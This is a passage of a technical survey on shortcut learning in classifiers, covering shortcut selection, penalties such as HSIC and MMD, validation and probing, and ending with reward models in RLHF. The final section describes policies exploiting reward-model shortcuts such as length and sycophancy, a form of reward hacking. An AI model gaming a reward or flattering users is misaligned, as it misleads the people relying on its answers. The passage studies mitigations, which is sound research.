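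Zheng and Makar (2022), in *Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification & removal*, show that balancing a small subset of the recorded labels is enough. In their setting, the task label and some of the recorded labels influence the image. The only recorded labels that need balancing are those that are related to the task label and also affect the image directly. Camera quality is one such label if clinics with better cameras see sicker patients. Kidney disease is not, because although it often accompanies diabetic eye disease, it doesn't otherwise change how the retina looks, and a network can detect it from the scan only through the eye disease.

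They turn the two conditions into two statistical tests for each label on the list:

1. Is the label related to Y once all the other recorded labels are known? If not, discard it.
2. Is the label related to the image once Y and all the other recorded labels are known? If not, discard it.

Kidney disease can pass the first test and fail the second. A camera setting that every clinic varies at random fails the first.

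The second test is hard to run because an image has many thousands of pixels, and general tests of independence lose power as the number of dimensions grows. Zheng and Makar therefore train a network on half of the data to predict all the recorded labels from the image. They then run the test on the other half, using the network's predictions in place of the raw pixels. They prove that, with unlimited data, this gives the same answer as testing the image itself if some network of the chosen type could predict every true shortcut perfectly. For binary labels, the error rate only needs to be lower than the share of the smallest subgroup. With their kernel test, the selected list converges to the true one as the data grow.

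The guarantee also requires the conditions that Makar and colleagues set for a single shortcut, except that overlap is needed only for the true shortcuts, not for the whole list. The image must not cause any of the recorded labels. Above all, each shortcut must have a label on the list.

After the selection, the method follows Makar and colleagues but allows several shortcuts of any type. The penalty is the weighted HSIC described earlier. To compute the weights without counting combinations, Zheng and Makar shuffle the task labels and train a classifier to distinguish shuffled pairs of task label and shortcut from real ones. Each pair's weight is the odds that it is shuffled. Among the 1,000 bird photographs, waterbirds on water make up 45% of the real pairs and 25% of the shuffled ones, so the odds are 25 to 45, or 0.56, the same weight as before.

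They tested the selection in 2022 on a version of Waterbirds with two shortcuts, the background and small black patches that imitate camera faults. Ten more labels were related to the bird but had no influence on the image. In all ten simulations, the method picked out exactly the two shortcuts. When they ran the second test on the raw images, they found both shortcuts in one simulation and only one of them in the other nine.

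Classifiers trained after these flawed selections, which missed a shortcut, did worse on inverted test data than classifiers trained with the correct list, but better than any classifier trained without the HSIC penalty. A classifier that used the penalty with all twelve labels was also less robust than one that used it with only the correct two.

A second experiment graded diabetic eye disease on a five-step scale. It had only one shortcut label, so it did not involve selection. The full method reached an AUROC of 0.72 on inverted data, compared with 0.69 for a plain network and 0.68 for weighting alone. Zheng and Makar call this a vast improvement, but the 0.72 has a standard error of 0.026, so the lead over the plain network is only about one standard error.

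### Guessing the shortcut from its correlation with the label

When Y is the only label, a method needs an assumption about which part of the representation is the shortcut. SITAR, the method in *Shortcut Invariance* (Pal, Varshney and Rai, 2025), assumes that it is the part most strongly correlated with Y.

The method starts with a β-VAE, a pair of networks that compress each image into a short list of numbers, the latent dimensions, and rebuild the image from them. A penalty of strength β pulls the latent dimensions towards independent bell curves, which encourages each of them to capture a separate factor, although the theorem of Locatello and colleagues rules out any guarantee. Training then repeats three steps for each batch:

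1. Compute r_j, the absolute correlation between latent dimension *j* and the task label.
2. Add random noise to every dimension, with a spread of α × r_j, so that the dimensions most correlated with the label receive the most noise.
3. Train the classifier to predict the label from the noisy dimensions, and to give nearly the same output with and without the noise.

A classifier that relies on a noisy dimension changes its output a great deal when the noise changes. Pal and colleagues show that, for small amounts of noise, the procedure amounts to adding

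α² Σ_j r_j² × (slope of the output with respect to dimension *j*)²

to the loss, along with a term for curvature and a factor that depends on the loss. It resembles the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues, with correlations in place of a hand-drawn mask and latent dimensions in place of pixels.

SITAR assumes that the strongest correlations with the label belong to the shortcut. This assumption can fail in the clear bird photographs. If one latent dimension records the kind of bird and another records the background, their correlations with the label are 1 and 0.8, so SITAR would penalise the intended feature about one and a half times as strongly as the shortcut. The assumption becomes plausible if the information about the bird is spread over many dimensions. If ten independent dimensions contribute equally to identifying the bird, each can have a correlation of at most 0.32 with the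 label, while the single background dimension still has 0.8. The method therefore discourages whatever is concentrated in a few dimensions, and it would treat a simple medical sign, such as one bright spot that defines a disease, in the same way as a hospital's metal token.

The main test, coloured MNIST, satisfies the assumption by construction. A quarter of its labels are wrong, so even a dimension that recorded the digit's class perfectly would have a correlation of only 0.5 with the label, while colour, which agrees with the label 90% of the time, has a correlation of 0.8. Pal and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.72 for the dimension that changed the colour, the highest of any dimension. In celebrity portraits, the dimension most correlated with blond hair mainly changed the person's apparent gender, which is the usual shortcut on that task. This result supports the assumption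 better, because nobody added wrong labels to weaken the intended feature.

The table shows accuracy on coloured digits when the colours are reversed in testing. The best possible score from shape alone is again 75%.

| Training images in which colour matches the label | No correction | SITAR |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no shortcut) | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| 70% | 66.7% | 70.2% |
| 90% | 27.3% | 71.5% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 70.3% |

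The results are steady across the range with the same settings. Where there is no shortcut, the method lowers accuracy by about 4 points, and by nearly 6 on data like the training data. Accuracy fell to about 10% when the latent dimensions were less separated (a small β). Noise of equal size in every dimension did not help.

The last row is consistent with the earlier conclusion that data alone cannot separate two features that always occur together, because the correlation rule adds outside knowledge. If the task had been to recognise the colour, with shape as the shortcut, the training images and labels could have been identical, and SITAR would still have discouraged the colour.

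The gains were smaller on photographs. Pal and colleagues removed every training example in which the shortcut did not match the label, and measured worst-group accuracy.

| Task and shortcut | No correction | Chroma-VAE | SITAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair, gender | 27.5% | 54.4% | 58.9% |
| Attractiveness, smiling | 15.3% | 53.1% | 61.0% |
| Waterbirds, background | 23.9% | 11.2% | 31.0% |

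Chroma-VAE, an earlier method, tries to confine the shortcut to one part of the latent dimensions and classifies from the rest. Random guessing would score about 50% in every group, so the portrait classifiers are only moderately useful, and the Waterbirds classifier does worse than chance on its worst group. Backgrounds vary widely and fill most of the picture, and the β-VAE did not isolate them in a few dimensions. In a different set-up, Surner and colleagues used 40 edited pairs to reach 83.9% on birds with no exceptions to the shortcut in the training data, which suggests that a little direct information about the shortcut can help a lot.

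SITAR did much better on features from a pretrained network, scoring 87.3% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on blond hair, compared with 72.6% and 47.2% without correction. But these training sets contained the usual exceptions to the shortcut, and the researchers chose among trained models by worst-group accuracy on validation data. That measure requires shortcut labels, so the results do not show how well the method works without them. A two-stage method that retrains on the examples a first network got wrong, with models chosen in the same way, scored within a percentage point of SITAR on both tasks.

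On tissue slides from hospitals that were absent from training, SITAR reached 83.3%, compared with 81.6% for ordinary training, but its results varied by about 2 points between runs. Kaur and colleagues judged the hospital to be uncorrelated with tumours in a data set of this kind. If that also holds here, a correlation with the label could reveal little.

### Fifty labelled images and a finished network

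With a small number of shortcut labels, there is no need to guess which internal dimensions are related to the shortcut. In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026) rank dimensions by correlation, as SITAR does, but with the shortcut label V instead of the task label Y. They apply their method to an already trained network and leave all of its weights unchanged.

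Single units in a network often respond to both the bird and the background, so switching them off would damage the classifier. The researchers therefore train a *sparse autoencoder* on the vector that the last layer receives. This small network rewrites the vector as a longer list of units, then reconstructs the vector from them. An L1 penalty on the units' activity keeps most units at zero for any one image, which tends to give each unit a narrower meaning. They then run the labelled images through the network, find the 1% of units whose activity correlates most with the shortcut, and set those to zero. The autoencoder rebuilds the vector without them, and the original last layer predicts from the result.

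They tested this on Waterbirds and on skin images, where coloured bandages appear beside half of the benign growths and only 0.5% of the malignant ones. The table gives worst-group accuracy with 25 labelled images per group. The other methods either retrain the last layer on labelled images or retrain on equal numbers from each group. ResNet50 is a newer and deeper network than AlexNet.

| Data and network | No correction | Last layer retrained | Equal groups | Units muted, four groups | Units muted, two groups |
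|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, ResNet50 | 33.5% | 20.6% | 27.7% | 74.9% | 74.3% |
| Skin, AlexNet | 38.6% | 47.0% | 45.2% | 52.8% | 51.6% |
| Waterbirds, ResNet50 | 67.9% | 78.4% | 59.0% | 83.3% | 81.8% |
| Waterbirds, AlexNet | 20.2% | 58.4% | 53.1% | 41.2% | 45.6% |

With so few labels, muting a few units clearly worked best on ResNet50, where both other methods made the skin classifier worse than it had been. More labels hardly changed the results of muting on ResNet50 but improved them on AlexNet, to 58.9% on the skin images and 50.3% on Waterbirds with 200 images per group. The other methods usually gained more from extra labels. With 200 images per group, retraining the last layer reached 73.0% on the skin images with ResNet50 and 66.1% with AlexNet, where it overtook muting. On Waterbirds with AlexNet, muting did worse than both other methods at every number of labels, so its success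 depends on whether the autoencoder finds units that are specific to the shortcut.

The last column of the table comes from 50 labelled images that all belong to one class, such as benign growths with and without bandages. In three of the four rows the loss was under 2 points, and in the fourth the result improved. One class can be enough because the diagnosis is the same in every image, so a correlation between a unit and the bandages suggests that the unit responds to the bandages rather than the diagnosis. A random sample of 50 training images would be worse. In the bird photographs, for example, a unit that responded only to the kind of bird would have a correlation of 0.8 with the background, so the method might mute it.

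Labelling only one class also saves work. If 0.5% of malignant growths and half of benign growths appear with a bandage, finding 25 images with bandages means looking through about 5,000 malignant images but only about 50 benign ones.

### When some of the shortcut labels are wrong

Zheng and Makar state that, under additional assumptions, mistakes in the selected list of shortcuts enter the error bound only to the fourth power, so halving the mistake would cut its contribution by a factor of 16. They leave the analysis to future work. Their claim concerns mistakes about which labels are on the list, and errors within a label itself can do more damage.

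Suppose an annotator records the wrong background for a random 10% of the 1,000 bird photographs. Of the 450 waterbirds on water, 45 are now recorded as being on land, along with 45 that really are on land. The rebalancing formula gives each of these 90 images a weight of 2.8 and each of the other 410 waterbirds a weight of 0.6. Photographs whose true background matches the bird then carry 74% of the total weight. This figure would be 50% with correct labels and 90% without weighting, so errors in a tenth of the labels remove more than half of the benefit of weighting.

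The label-conditional penalty is less affected by the same errors. Among waterbirds, 99% of the images recorded as "water" and 50% of those recorded as "land" actually show water. A representation of the background therefore still differs between the two recorded groups. The difference is about half what it would be with correct labels, so the squared MMD falls to about a quarter. A representation of the bird alone still has a penalty of zero. Random errors weaken the penalty without changing which representations satisfy it. A larger λ can compensate for the weakening, but not for the extra sampling noise.

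Errors in the background labels do more harm when they depend on the bird. Suppose an annotator who can't make out a blurred background tends to write "water" on seeing webbed feet. The recorded background is then correlated with webbed feet even among waterbirds, so the penalty discourages the network from representing the feet.

Random errors are concentrated in the rare combinations, so a designer can find most of them by rechecking only those examples. In this example, the recorded background does not match the bird in 180 photographs. Rechecking these finds 90 of the 100 errors, and correcting them leaves the weighted data almost exactly balanced.

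## Setting the penalty strength and checking the result

To choose λ, a designer usually trains networks with several values and keeps the value that gives the best results on validation data, which are examples held out from training. Validation data normally come from the same source as the training data, so the shortcut predicts the label there too. In the foggy bird photographs, for example, the rule that falls back on the background is 96% accurate on such data, while the bird-only rule is 80% accurate. Selecting by validation accuracy therefore leads to a λ near zero.

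The same problem arises with clear photographs if no network classifies them all correctly. Nine in ten validation photographs show a bird on its usual background, so a gain of one percentage point in accuracy on these outweighs a loss of eight points on the rest. Two hypothetical networks illustrate this.

| λ | Usual background | Exceptions | Ordinary validation accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
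| Small | 97% | 60% | 93.3% | 78.5% |
| Larger | 92% | 88% | 91.6% | 90.0% |

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared seven training methods on four data sets. When they selected networks by average validation accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, worst-group accuracy on test data fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. Group DRO, which uses the shortcut labels V throughout training, reached a worst-group accuracy of only 65.6% when they selected it without V, while a plain network reached 73.5% when they used V only for selection. A designer who has only a few shortcut labels should therefore use them for validation data first. Work from 2025 still depends on such data. Pal and colleagues selected networks by worst-group accuracy, and Kavak and colleagues used unbiased validation images.

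### Selection criteria and the labels they need

| Criterion | Labels for the validation data | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | Y | Rewards use of the shortcut |
| Two-step cross-validation | Y and V | Networks can pass because the data are few |
| Worst-group accuracy | Y and V | Depends on one small group |
| Accuracy on a balanced set | Y, plus V to assemble the set | Uses up rare examples |

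Two-step cross-validation comes from Makar and colleagues, who designed it because an MMD penalty can overfit. A network may learn a representation in which the two backgrounds look alike on the training photographs but differ on new ones. Weight decay carries no such risk, because it depends only on the weights. Their procedure has two steps:

1. Divide the validation data into five folds and compute the weighted MMD on each. Discard the network if a t-test finds that the mean of the five values differs significantly from zero (p < 0.05).
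2. Among the remaining networks, choose the one that performs best on the validation data, after applying the rebalancing weights.

In Makar and colleagues' 2022 bird experiment, this procedure gave more robust networks than ordinary selection, although training with the weighted penalty made a larger difference. They used only ordinary selection for the networks without an MMD penalty, so part of the full method's lead over those networks may come from how they chose λ.

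The MMD may be large even when the result is not significant. With five folds, the mean is significant only if it exceeds about 1.24 times the standard deviation between folds, and estimates from smaller folds vary more. If the designer holds out 200 of the 1,000 bird photographs, each fold has 40, including about two waterbirds on land and two landbirds on water. Each of these four has nine times the weight of an ordinary photograph, so the five values may differ so much that a network that relies on the background still passes.

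The test can also reject a good network. The estimate of MMD² that Makar and colleagues use includes the similarity of each photograph to itself, which is always 1, so it averages above zero even when the groups have identical distributions. With 100 equally weighted photographs per background and an average similarity of 0.6 between different photographs, this excess is 0.008. If the estimate varies little between folds, the excess will be statistically significant in the t-test.

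A designer can correct for the excess by repeatedly shuffling the recorded backgrounds among photographs of the same kind of bird, recomputing the MMD each time, and comparing the real value with the shuffled ones. To guard against too little data, the designer can set a maximum acceptable MMD in advance and keep only networks whose confidence interval for the MMD lies entirely below it.

Worst-group accuracy needs no such test and no choice of kernel, and it falls whichever way the network uses the shortcut. Balanced accuracy can hide the direction of that use. A network that scores 95% on ordinary photographs and 75% on exceptions has a balanced accuracy of 85%. So does a network that uses the background in reverse and scores 75% on ordinary photographs and 95% on exceptions.

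When exceptions are rare, a balanced validation set can use up the examples needed for training. In the bird data, 50 photographs of each combination would take all 100 exceptions. Taking 50 new photographs of waterbirds on land avoids this, provided that they otherwise resemble the existing ones.

### Fifty photographs of a rare combination

Suppose the validation data contain 50 waterbirds on land, and a network classifies 80% of them correctly. The standard error of this figure is

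√(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) = 0.057,

or 5.7 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 69% to 91%. Two settings of λ that score 78% and 84% differ by three photographs. Even though both networks face the same 50 birds, the comparison remains uncertain. If one network is right on seven birds that the other misses, and the other is right on four that the first misses, the standard error of the difference is 6.6 points. Small differences between settings therefore mean nothing here.

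Trying many settings also makes the best score misleading. If 20 networks all have a true accuracy of 80% and their errors are independent, the highest of the 20 scores will average about 91%. Networks tested on the same photographs share some errors, so the real inflation is smaller, but the designer still needs a separate test set for the final figure. Choosing settings using the shifted test images, as Dembinsky and colleagues may have done, exaggerates gains for the same reason.

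Reducing the standard error to one point takes 1,600 photographs of waterbirds on land, which requires 32,000 validation photographs if that group is 5% of the data. An option that needs fewer photographs is to average accuracy over the two rare combinations, which cuts the standard error to 4 points, and to treat settings within one standard error of the best as tied. Training each setting several times from different random starts then shows how much of the remaining difference comes from randomness in training. Idrissi and colleagues ran each setting five times, and the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy reached 7.7 points for one method.

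### Too weak and too strong

Hong and colleagues varied λ over several orders of magnitude for the four penalties on feature weights from the previous section, with ten runs per setting. Every penalty left the shortcut in place when λ was too small, while too large a λ removed the shortcut but left the model unable to predict the label.

A simplified loss shows why the two ends exist. Let *a* be the weight on the bird and *b* the weight on the background, and suppose that training without a penalty would set both to 1. The penalty acts mainly on the background, but a hundredth of it falls on the bird, for instance because of sampling error or an inaccurate mask:

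(*a* − 1)² + (*b* − 1)² + λ(*b*² + 0.01*a*²).

The minimum is at *a* = 1/(1 + 0.01λ) and *b* = 1/(1 + λ).

| λ | Weight on the bird | Weight on the background |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

Values of λ around 10 work well. If half of the penalty, rather than a hundredth, fell on the bird, λ = 10 would reduce the bird's weight to 0.17, and no value of λ would remove the background while keeping the bird. The useful range of λ therefore measures how well the auxiliary information separates the two features.

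Hong and colleagues' results on real data fit this pattern. On the coloured digits, they report that raising λ from 0.001 to 0.1 increased the AUROC by nearly 0.9 on test images with reversed colours. On MNLI, the loss of predictive performance mentioned earlier began when λ exceeded 0.01, so the sweep found no good setting. They also say that λ works over a broad range, from 0.0001 to 0.1, but this can't apply to the digits if performance there changed so sharply between 0.001 and 0.1.

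Values of λ do not carry over from one penalty to another. Makar and colleagues searched λ values of 10³, 10⁵ and 10⁷, together with kernel bandwidths of 10, 100 and 1,000. When representations lie much closer together than the bandwidth, MMD² shrinks with the square of the bandwidth, so raising the bandwidth from 10 to 1,000 reduces the penalty for the same difference between groups by a factor of 10,000. A designer should search λ and the bandwidth together, in steps of ten or a hundred, and refine the search only if the settings give distinguishable results on the validation data.

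### Testing what the network uses

The most basic check is to measure accuracy on balanced and inverted test sets. If accuracy is much lower on the inverted set, the network still uses the shortcut. If it is higher there, the network probably uses the shortcut in reverse. Equal but low accuracy suggests that the penalty has suppressed the intended feature. The designer should also report accuracy for each combination of bird and background, because an average can hide low accuracy on one of them.

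Low accuracy on the exceptions has an innocent explanation if those photographs are simply harder. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, allow for this with a *spuriousness score*:

| 1 − (network's accuracy on the exceptions) / (clean classifier's accuracy on the exceptions) |.

The clean classifier cannot have learned the shortcut, because its training data contain only one value of V, such as water backgrounds. If it scores 90% on the exceptions and the network scores 60%, the spuriousness score is 0.33. If both score 60%, the spuriousness score is zero, and the exceptions are just difficult. In the bird data, though, 90% of the photographs with water backgrounds show waterbirds, so the clean classifier would be biased towards predicting "waterbird". The designer has to balance the two kinds of bird in its training data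 before training it.

A more direct check is to change only the shortcut and measure how much the prediction moves. Kumar, Tan and Sharma did this with artificial text, where the task was to detect number words and the shortcut was sentence length. They lengthened or shortened each sentence and recorded the change in predicted probability, which correlated with the spuriousness score (0.83). For a numerical shortcut, Hong and colleagues fed 100 random shortcut values into the model and took the standard deviation of the outputs, which is zero if the model ignores the shortcut.

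This check also detects dependence that cancels out in group averages, such as errors on small birds over water and large birds over land. As with matched pairs, an edit that damages the bird can itself change the prediction. Pasting the same bird onto a different lake is a control, and only a larger change than the control produces is evidence of shortcut use.

Shortcut-only inputs contain a background but no bird. If the network's answers match the usual bird for that background more than half the time, it has learned the link. With 200 such images the standard error is 3.5 points, so 53% is no evidence of a link and 65% is strong evidence. But a network with a high score might use the background only when no bird is visible, as the better rule in the foggy example does, and a network that scores 50% might still use the background, but only in combination with the bird. This check can therefore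 only supplement the others.

### What a probe can and cannot show

A probe is a classifier trained to predict V from the finished network's representation φ. If it succeeds, φ contains information about V, but the last layer may not use that information. The probe may also succeed using only information about the kind of bird, which predicts the background in 90% of the original photographs.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma proved that a probe can rely on the intended feature even when this does not improve its accuracy. Their proof concerns classifiers that maximise the margin, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest examples. Suppose φ has one coordinate for the background and one for the bird, and consider the photographs with water backgrounds:

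- Waterbirds on water have a background coordinate of 1 and a bird coordinate of 1.
- Landbirds on water have clearer backgrounds, with a background coordinate of 2 and a bird coordinate of −1.

Photographs with land backgrounds have the same values with opposite signs. A probe that uses only the background coordinate is always right, with a margin of 1. Giving the background a weight of 0.89 and the bird a weight of 0.45 increases the margin to 1.34, so the trained probe uses both. The result holds only if the hardest backgrounds appear with their usual birds, which is likely when exceptions to this pairing are rare.

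This matters for methods that use a probe to remove the shortcut. *Null-space projection* trains a linear probe for V, deletes the direction in φ that the probe uses, and repeats. In the example, deleting that direction removes part of the bird and mixes what remains with the background. Kumar, Tan and Sharma tested the method in 2022 on classifiers that did not use the shortcut, so it should have changed nothing. On MNLI, accuracy fell to chance whenever V and Y were correlated, and on two sets of tweets it fell below 60%. Stopping early did not solve the problem. In one run on the artificial text, when accuracy began to drop, the classifier depended more on sentence length than it had at the start.

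They recommend testing any removal method the same way, by applying it to a clean classifier and checking whether the classifier stays clean. Adversarial training failed this test too. The experiments also undermine the common inference that a fall in task accuracy after removing V from φ shows that the network had used V.

A shortcut can remain even when a probe fails to detect it. The probe may be too simple, as when a linear probe misses a background encoded in the size of a coordinate rather than its sign. Kumar, Tan and Sharma proved that a linear encoder that keeps the shortcut can give the adversary exactly the same accuracy as one that removes it, while achieving a larger margin on the task. On MNLI, the adversary's accuracy fell only to about the level of the correlation between Y and V. Complete removal would give the same accuracy, but the spuriousness score remained well above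 zero.

Their argument also qualifies the results of Elazar and Goldberg, who counted recoverable information about race as a failure of adversarial training. If the last layer does not use that information, predictions do not depend on it. The information still matters if others will reuse φ, or if they must not be able to infer race from it.

A probe is more informative if the designer trains it on images of only one kind of bird, so that the bird gives no clue to the background, or on balanced data, as Müller and Berens did in 2026. The probe should also be a new classifier, separate from any adversary used in training, and the designer should try more than one type.

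### Simple methods that a penalty must beat

Rebalancing uses the same shortcut labels as most penalties but has no λ to set. Idrissi and colleagues compared two forms of it, group reweighting and group subsampling. Group reweighting samples rare combinations of Y and V more often, as Müller and Berens did. Group subsampling discards examples until every combination has as few examples as the rarest. The table gives worst-group accuracy for the networks in their 2021 study. In CivilComments, a set of online comments, the task is to detect toxicity and the shortcut is the mention of a demographic group.

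| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| Group reweighting | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Group subsampling | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% |

The smallest combination in Waterbirds has 56 images, so subsampling kept only 224 of 4,795 images, yet it still had the highest average. Careful selection also made the plain network a strong competitor. It scored 85.5% on Waterbirds, slightly above the 84.5% that Kaur and colleagues reported for their adaptive penalty. Their own plain network had scored 66.0%. The training set-ups differ, but the 19.5-point gap between the two plain networks shows how easily a weak baseline can make a penalty look more effective than it is.

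MNLI is the exception, with Group DRO more than 8 points ahead. Only about 7% of MNLI's sentence pairs contain one of the negation words, so Idrissi and colleagues suggest that full balancing is too drastic for such a mild shortcut.

Without early stopping or strong weight decay, the worst-group accuracy of reweighting fell by 12 points on average, compared with 1.5 points for subsampling. The best reweighted network on Waterbirds came after only 3 of 360 passes through the data. As explained earlier, the effect of weights can fade with long training, whereas discarding examples changes the rule the network finally learns. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that subsampling helps maximum-margin classifiers do better on their worst group when extreme feature values are fairly common. A designer who combines weights with an MMD penalty should therefore tune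 the length of training along with λ.

Retraining only the last layer, which Kirichenko and colleagues proposed in 2022, is another baseline that takes little compute. The designer trains a network in the usual way, freezes φ, and fits a new last layer h on a small balanced set. This leaves information about the background in φ, but it can work when φ already encodes the bird well, because the new layer only has to avoid using the background.

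In the 2026 tests by Ahsan and colleagues, retraining the last layer of ResNet50 on 25 images per group helped on Waterbirds but made the skin classifier worse. The last layer of a large network may have thousands of weights, so 100 images are probably too few to fit it reliably.

In the 2025 and 2026 comparisons by Kavak and colleagues and by Müller and Berens, a penalty often added only about a point to Group DRO or rebalancing when the shortcut had two values. Penalties are more clearly useful when the shortcut is continuous, when φ must not contain V, or when some combinations never occur and the designer has masks or matched pairs. For a fair comparison, the baseline and the penalty should receive the same shortcut labels, number of trial settings and selection criterion.

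### From symptom to next step

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| High ordinary accuracy, much lower on the inverted set | λ is too small, or the selection criterion rewards the shortcut | Select by worst-group accuracy and increase λ tenfold |
| Higher accuracy on the inverted set than on the balanced set | The network uses the shortcut in reverse | Recheck the causal graph, then rebalance or condition on Y |
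| Accuracy falls for every combination as λ grows | The penalty suppresses the intended feature | Reduce λ, use larger batches, or correct masks and pairs |
| The network gives every input the same answer | λ is far too large | Start near zero and increase λ during training |
| MMD near zero in training but not in validation | The penalty has overfitted | Use larger batches or stop training earlier |
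| The best λ changes from run to run | Too few rare examples in validation | Repeat runs, treat close scores as ties, and collect more exceptions |
| A probe finds V, but changing the shortcut leaves predictions the same | φ contains the shortcut and the last layer ignores it | Accept this, unless φ must not reveal V |
| Probes fail, but changing the shortcut changes predictions | The probes are too weak, or the edits damage the intended feature | Try other probes and run the control edit |
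| All combinations score equally, but changing the shortcut changes predictions | Errors cancel within groups | Add a penalty on matched pairs |
| Every check succeeds, but accuracy drops at a new site | An unrecorded shortcut, or a change in the intended feature | Examine the new errors and label what they have in common |
| The penalty does no better than rebalancing | The shortcut labels alone bring the gain | Use rebalancing |

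## Reward models and language-model fine-tuning

A reward model takes an input X, consisting of a prompt and a language model's response, and outputs a score r(X) that estimates how much people would like the response. Developers then train a language model, called the policy, to write responses that score higher. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A shortcut does more damage in a reward model than in a classifier, because the policy learns to exploit it. For example, if longer responses score higher, the policy learns to write longer responses.

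### From pairs of responses to a policy

The training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a record of which one an annotator chose. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that the annotator chooses response 1 over response 2 is σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). The reward model is usually a language model whose last layer returns a single number, and training minimises

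−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Annotators tend to prefer longer responses and may prefer ones that agree with them. Length and agreement therefore predict the label Y (chosen or rejected), and the reward model can use them as shortcuts. Favouring agreement over truth is called *sycophancy*.

The policy then maximises its average reward minus β times its divergence from the starting model. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) restates the known solution, in which the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(r/β), where r is the response's reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose two responses are equally good, but the longer one scores 0.5 more. The reward model then predicts that annotators will prefer the longer one only 62% of the time. With β = 0.1, the odds of the longer response grow by a factor of e⁵, or about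 148, so a policy that started with even odds will write the longer response 99% of the time.

### A length score to throw away

*ODIN* (2024) describes an early remedy that uses response length as the shortcut label V. Its reward model has two outputs on top of a shared representation, a quality score r_Q and a length score r_L. Their sum has to predict the annotators' choices, and training adds the penalty

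|ρ(r_Q, V)| − ρ(r_L, V),

where ρ is the ordinary correlation across a batch. The penalty is lowest when r_L follows length perfectly and r_Q is uncorrelated with it. Reinforcement learning then uses r_Q alone.

The researchers judged policies by plotting their win score against response length, because the language models used as judges also favour long responses. At equal length, policies trained on r_Q did better than policies trained on an ordinary reward with a per-token penalty. However, zero correlation with length doesn't make r_Q independent of length, since it could still be highest for medium-length responses. Later results are less impressive. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained this design on mathematics, and it ranked 68.8% of pairs correctly, compared with 67.9% for an ordinary reward model.

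### Penalising differences between bins

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, replaced the correlation with the MMD and extended the idea to other shortcuts. They sort responses into bins by the value of V, such as ranges of length, and minimise

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) + λ Σ MMD(rewards in bin *m*, rewards in bin *m*′),

where the sum runs over all pairs of bins. (Their text describes the penalty on φ, but the printed objective applies it to the reward.) The *unconditional* version compares all responses and so enforces overall independence. The *conditional* version compares chosen responses with chosen ones and rejected with rejected, which enforces independence given Y. All their experiments used Llama-3 8B, a model from 2024, for both the reward model and the policy.

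For sycophancy, they put "Yes, you are right." before the chosen response in 80% of pairs and before the rejected one in the other 20%. After reinforcement learning, they sampled 50 responses to each test prompt and counted the prompts for which all 50 contained the phrase.

| Reward model | Prompts where all 50 responses have the phrase |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 92.67% |
| Unconditional penalty | 62.64% |
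| Conditional penalty | 19.78% |

The ranking agrees with the causal analysis of the bird photographs, since the researchers placed the phrase according to the label.

The size of the improvement is harder to judge. If every response had the same chance *p* of containing the phrase, all 50 responses to a prompt would contain it with probability *p*⁵⁰. The three percentages would then correspond to *p* values of 99.8%, 99.1% and 96.8%, a very small improvement. But 19.78% could also mean that about a fifth of the prompts always produce the phrase and the rest never do. The user in these prompts suggests the correct answer, so the experiment measures a verbal habit rather than agreement with mistakes.

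In a second experiment, the policy classified reviews as positive or negative, and the shortcut was the mention of a concept, such as food in restaurant reviews. Each cell below gives the accuracy on reviews that mention the concept, then the size of the bias towards one answer when the concept appears. Both are averages over three concepts.

| Reviews | No penalty | Conditional | Unconditional |
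|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants (Yelp) | 70.1%, 13.9 | 98.6%, 0.6 | 97.7%, 3.8 |
| Films (IMDB) | 73.9%, 18.2 | 57.6%, 6.2 | 88.0%, 11.7 |
| Shoes (Amazon) | 67.0%, 9.9 | 82.4%, 1.8 | 65.3%, 2.3 |

On film reviews, the conditional penalty gave the lowest bias by making the classifier not much better than chance. Sampling error or the choice of λ is the more likely cause of this failure, since the causal structure doesn't explain it. Each review appears once with the right answer (chosen) and once with the wrong one (rejected), so the concept is equally common in both groups and a perfect reward satisfies both constraints.

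For demographic bias, the researchers formed 60 bins from combinations of age, gender and race. The average influence of these attributes on yes-or-no decisions fell from 0.121 without a penalty to 0.084 with the conditional penalty and 0.058 with the unconditional one. But when a person's name was the only clue to gender, the influence of gender rose from 0.181 to 0.264 under the conditional penalty. Win rates judged by GPT-4o changed little.

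For length, they trained 60 policies with reward models that used 10, 20 or 30 bins, and compared them with 56 policies trained without the MMD penalty, most of which used a per-token penalty instead. They report the results as plots, in which the reward models trained with the MMD penalty produced better policies. A larger λ also ranked shorter responses higher, which could mean that the reward had become neutral about length or that it had begun to favour short responses. The MMD estimates must also have been noisy, because a batch of 128 pairs spread over 30 bins leaves about nine responses per bin, or about four each of chosen and rejected responses.

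### A split without shortcut labels

Yang and colleagues wanted a method that works when nobody has named the shortcut. They divide the representation into a part φ_Y of 128 numbers, from which the reward model computes its score, and a part φ_V of 512 numbers, which is meant to absorb everything irrelevant. No shortcut label enters the training. Instead, four requirements shape the two parts:

- φ_Y has to predict which response the annotator chose.
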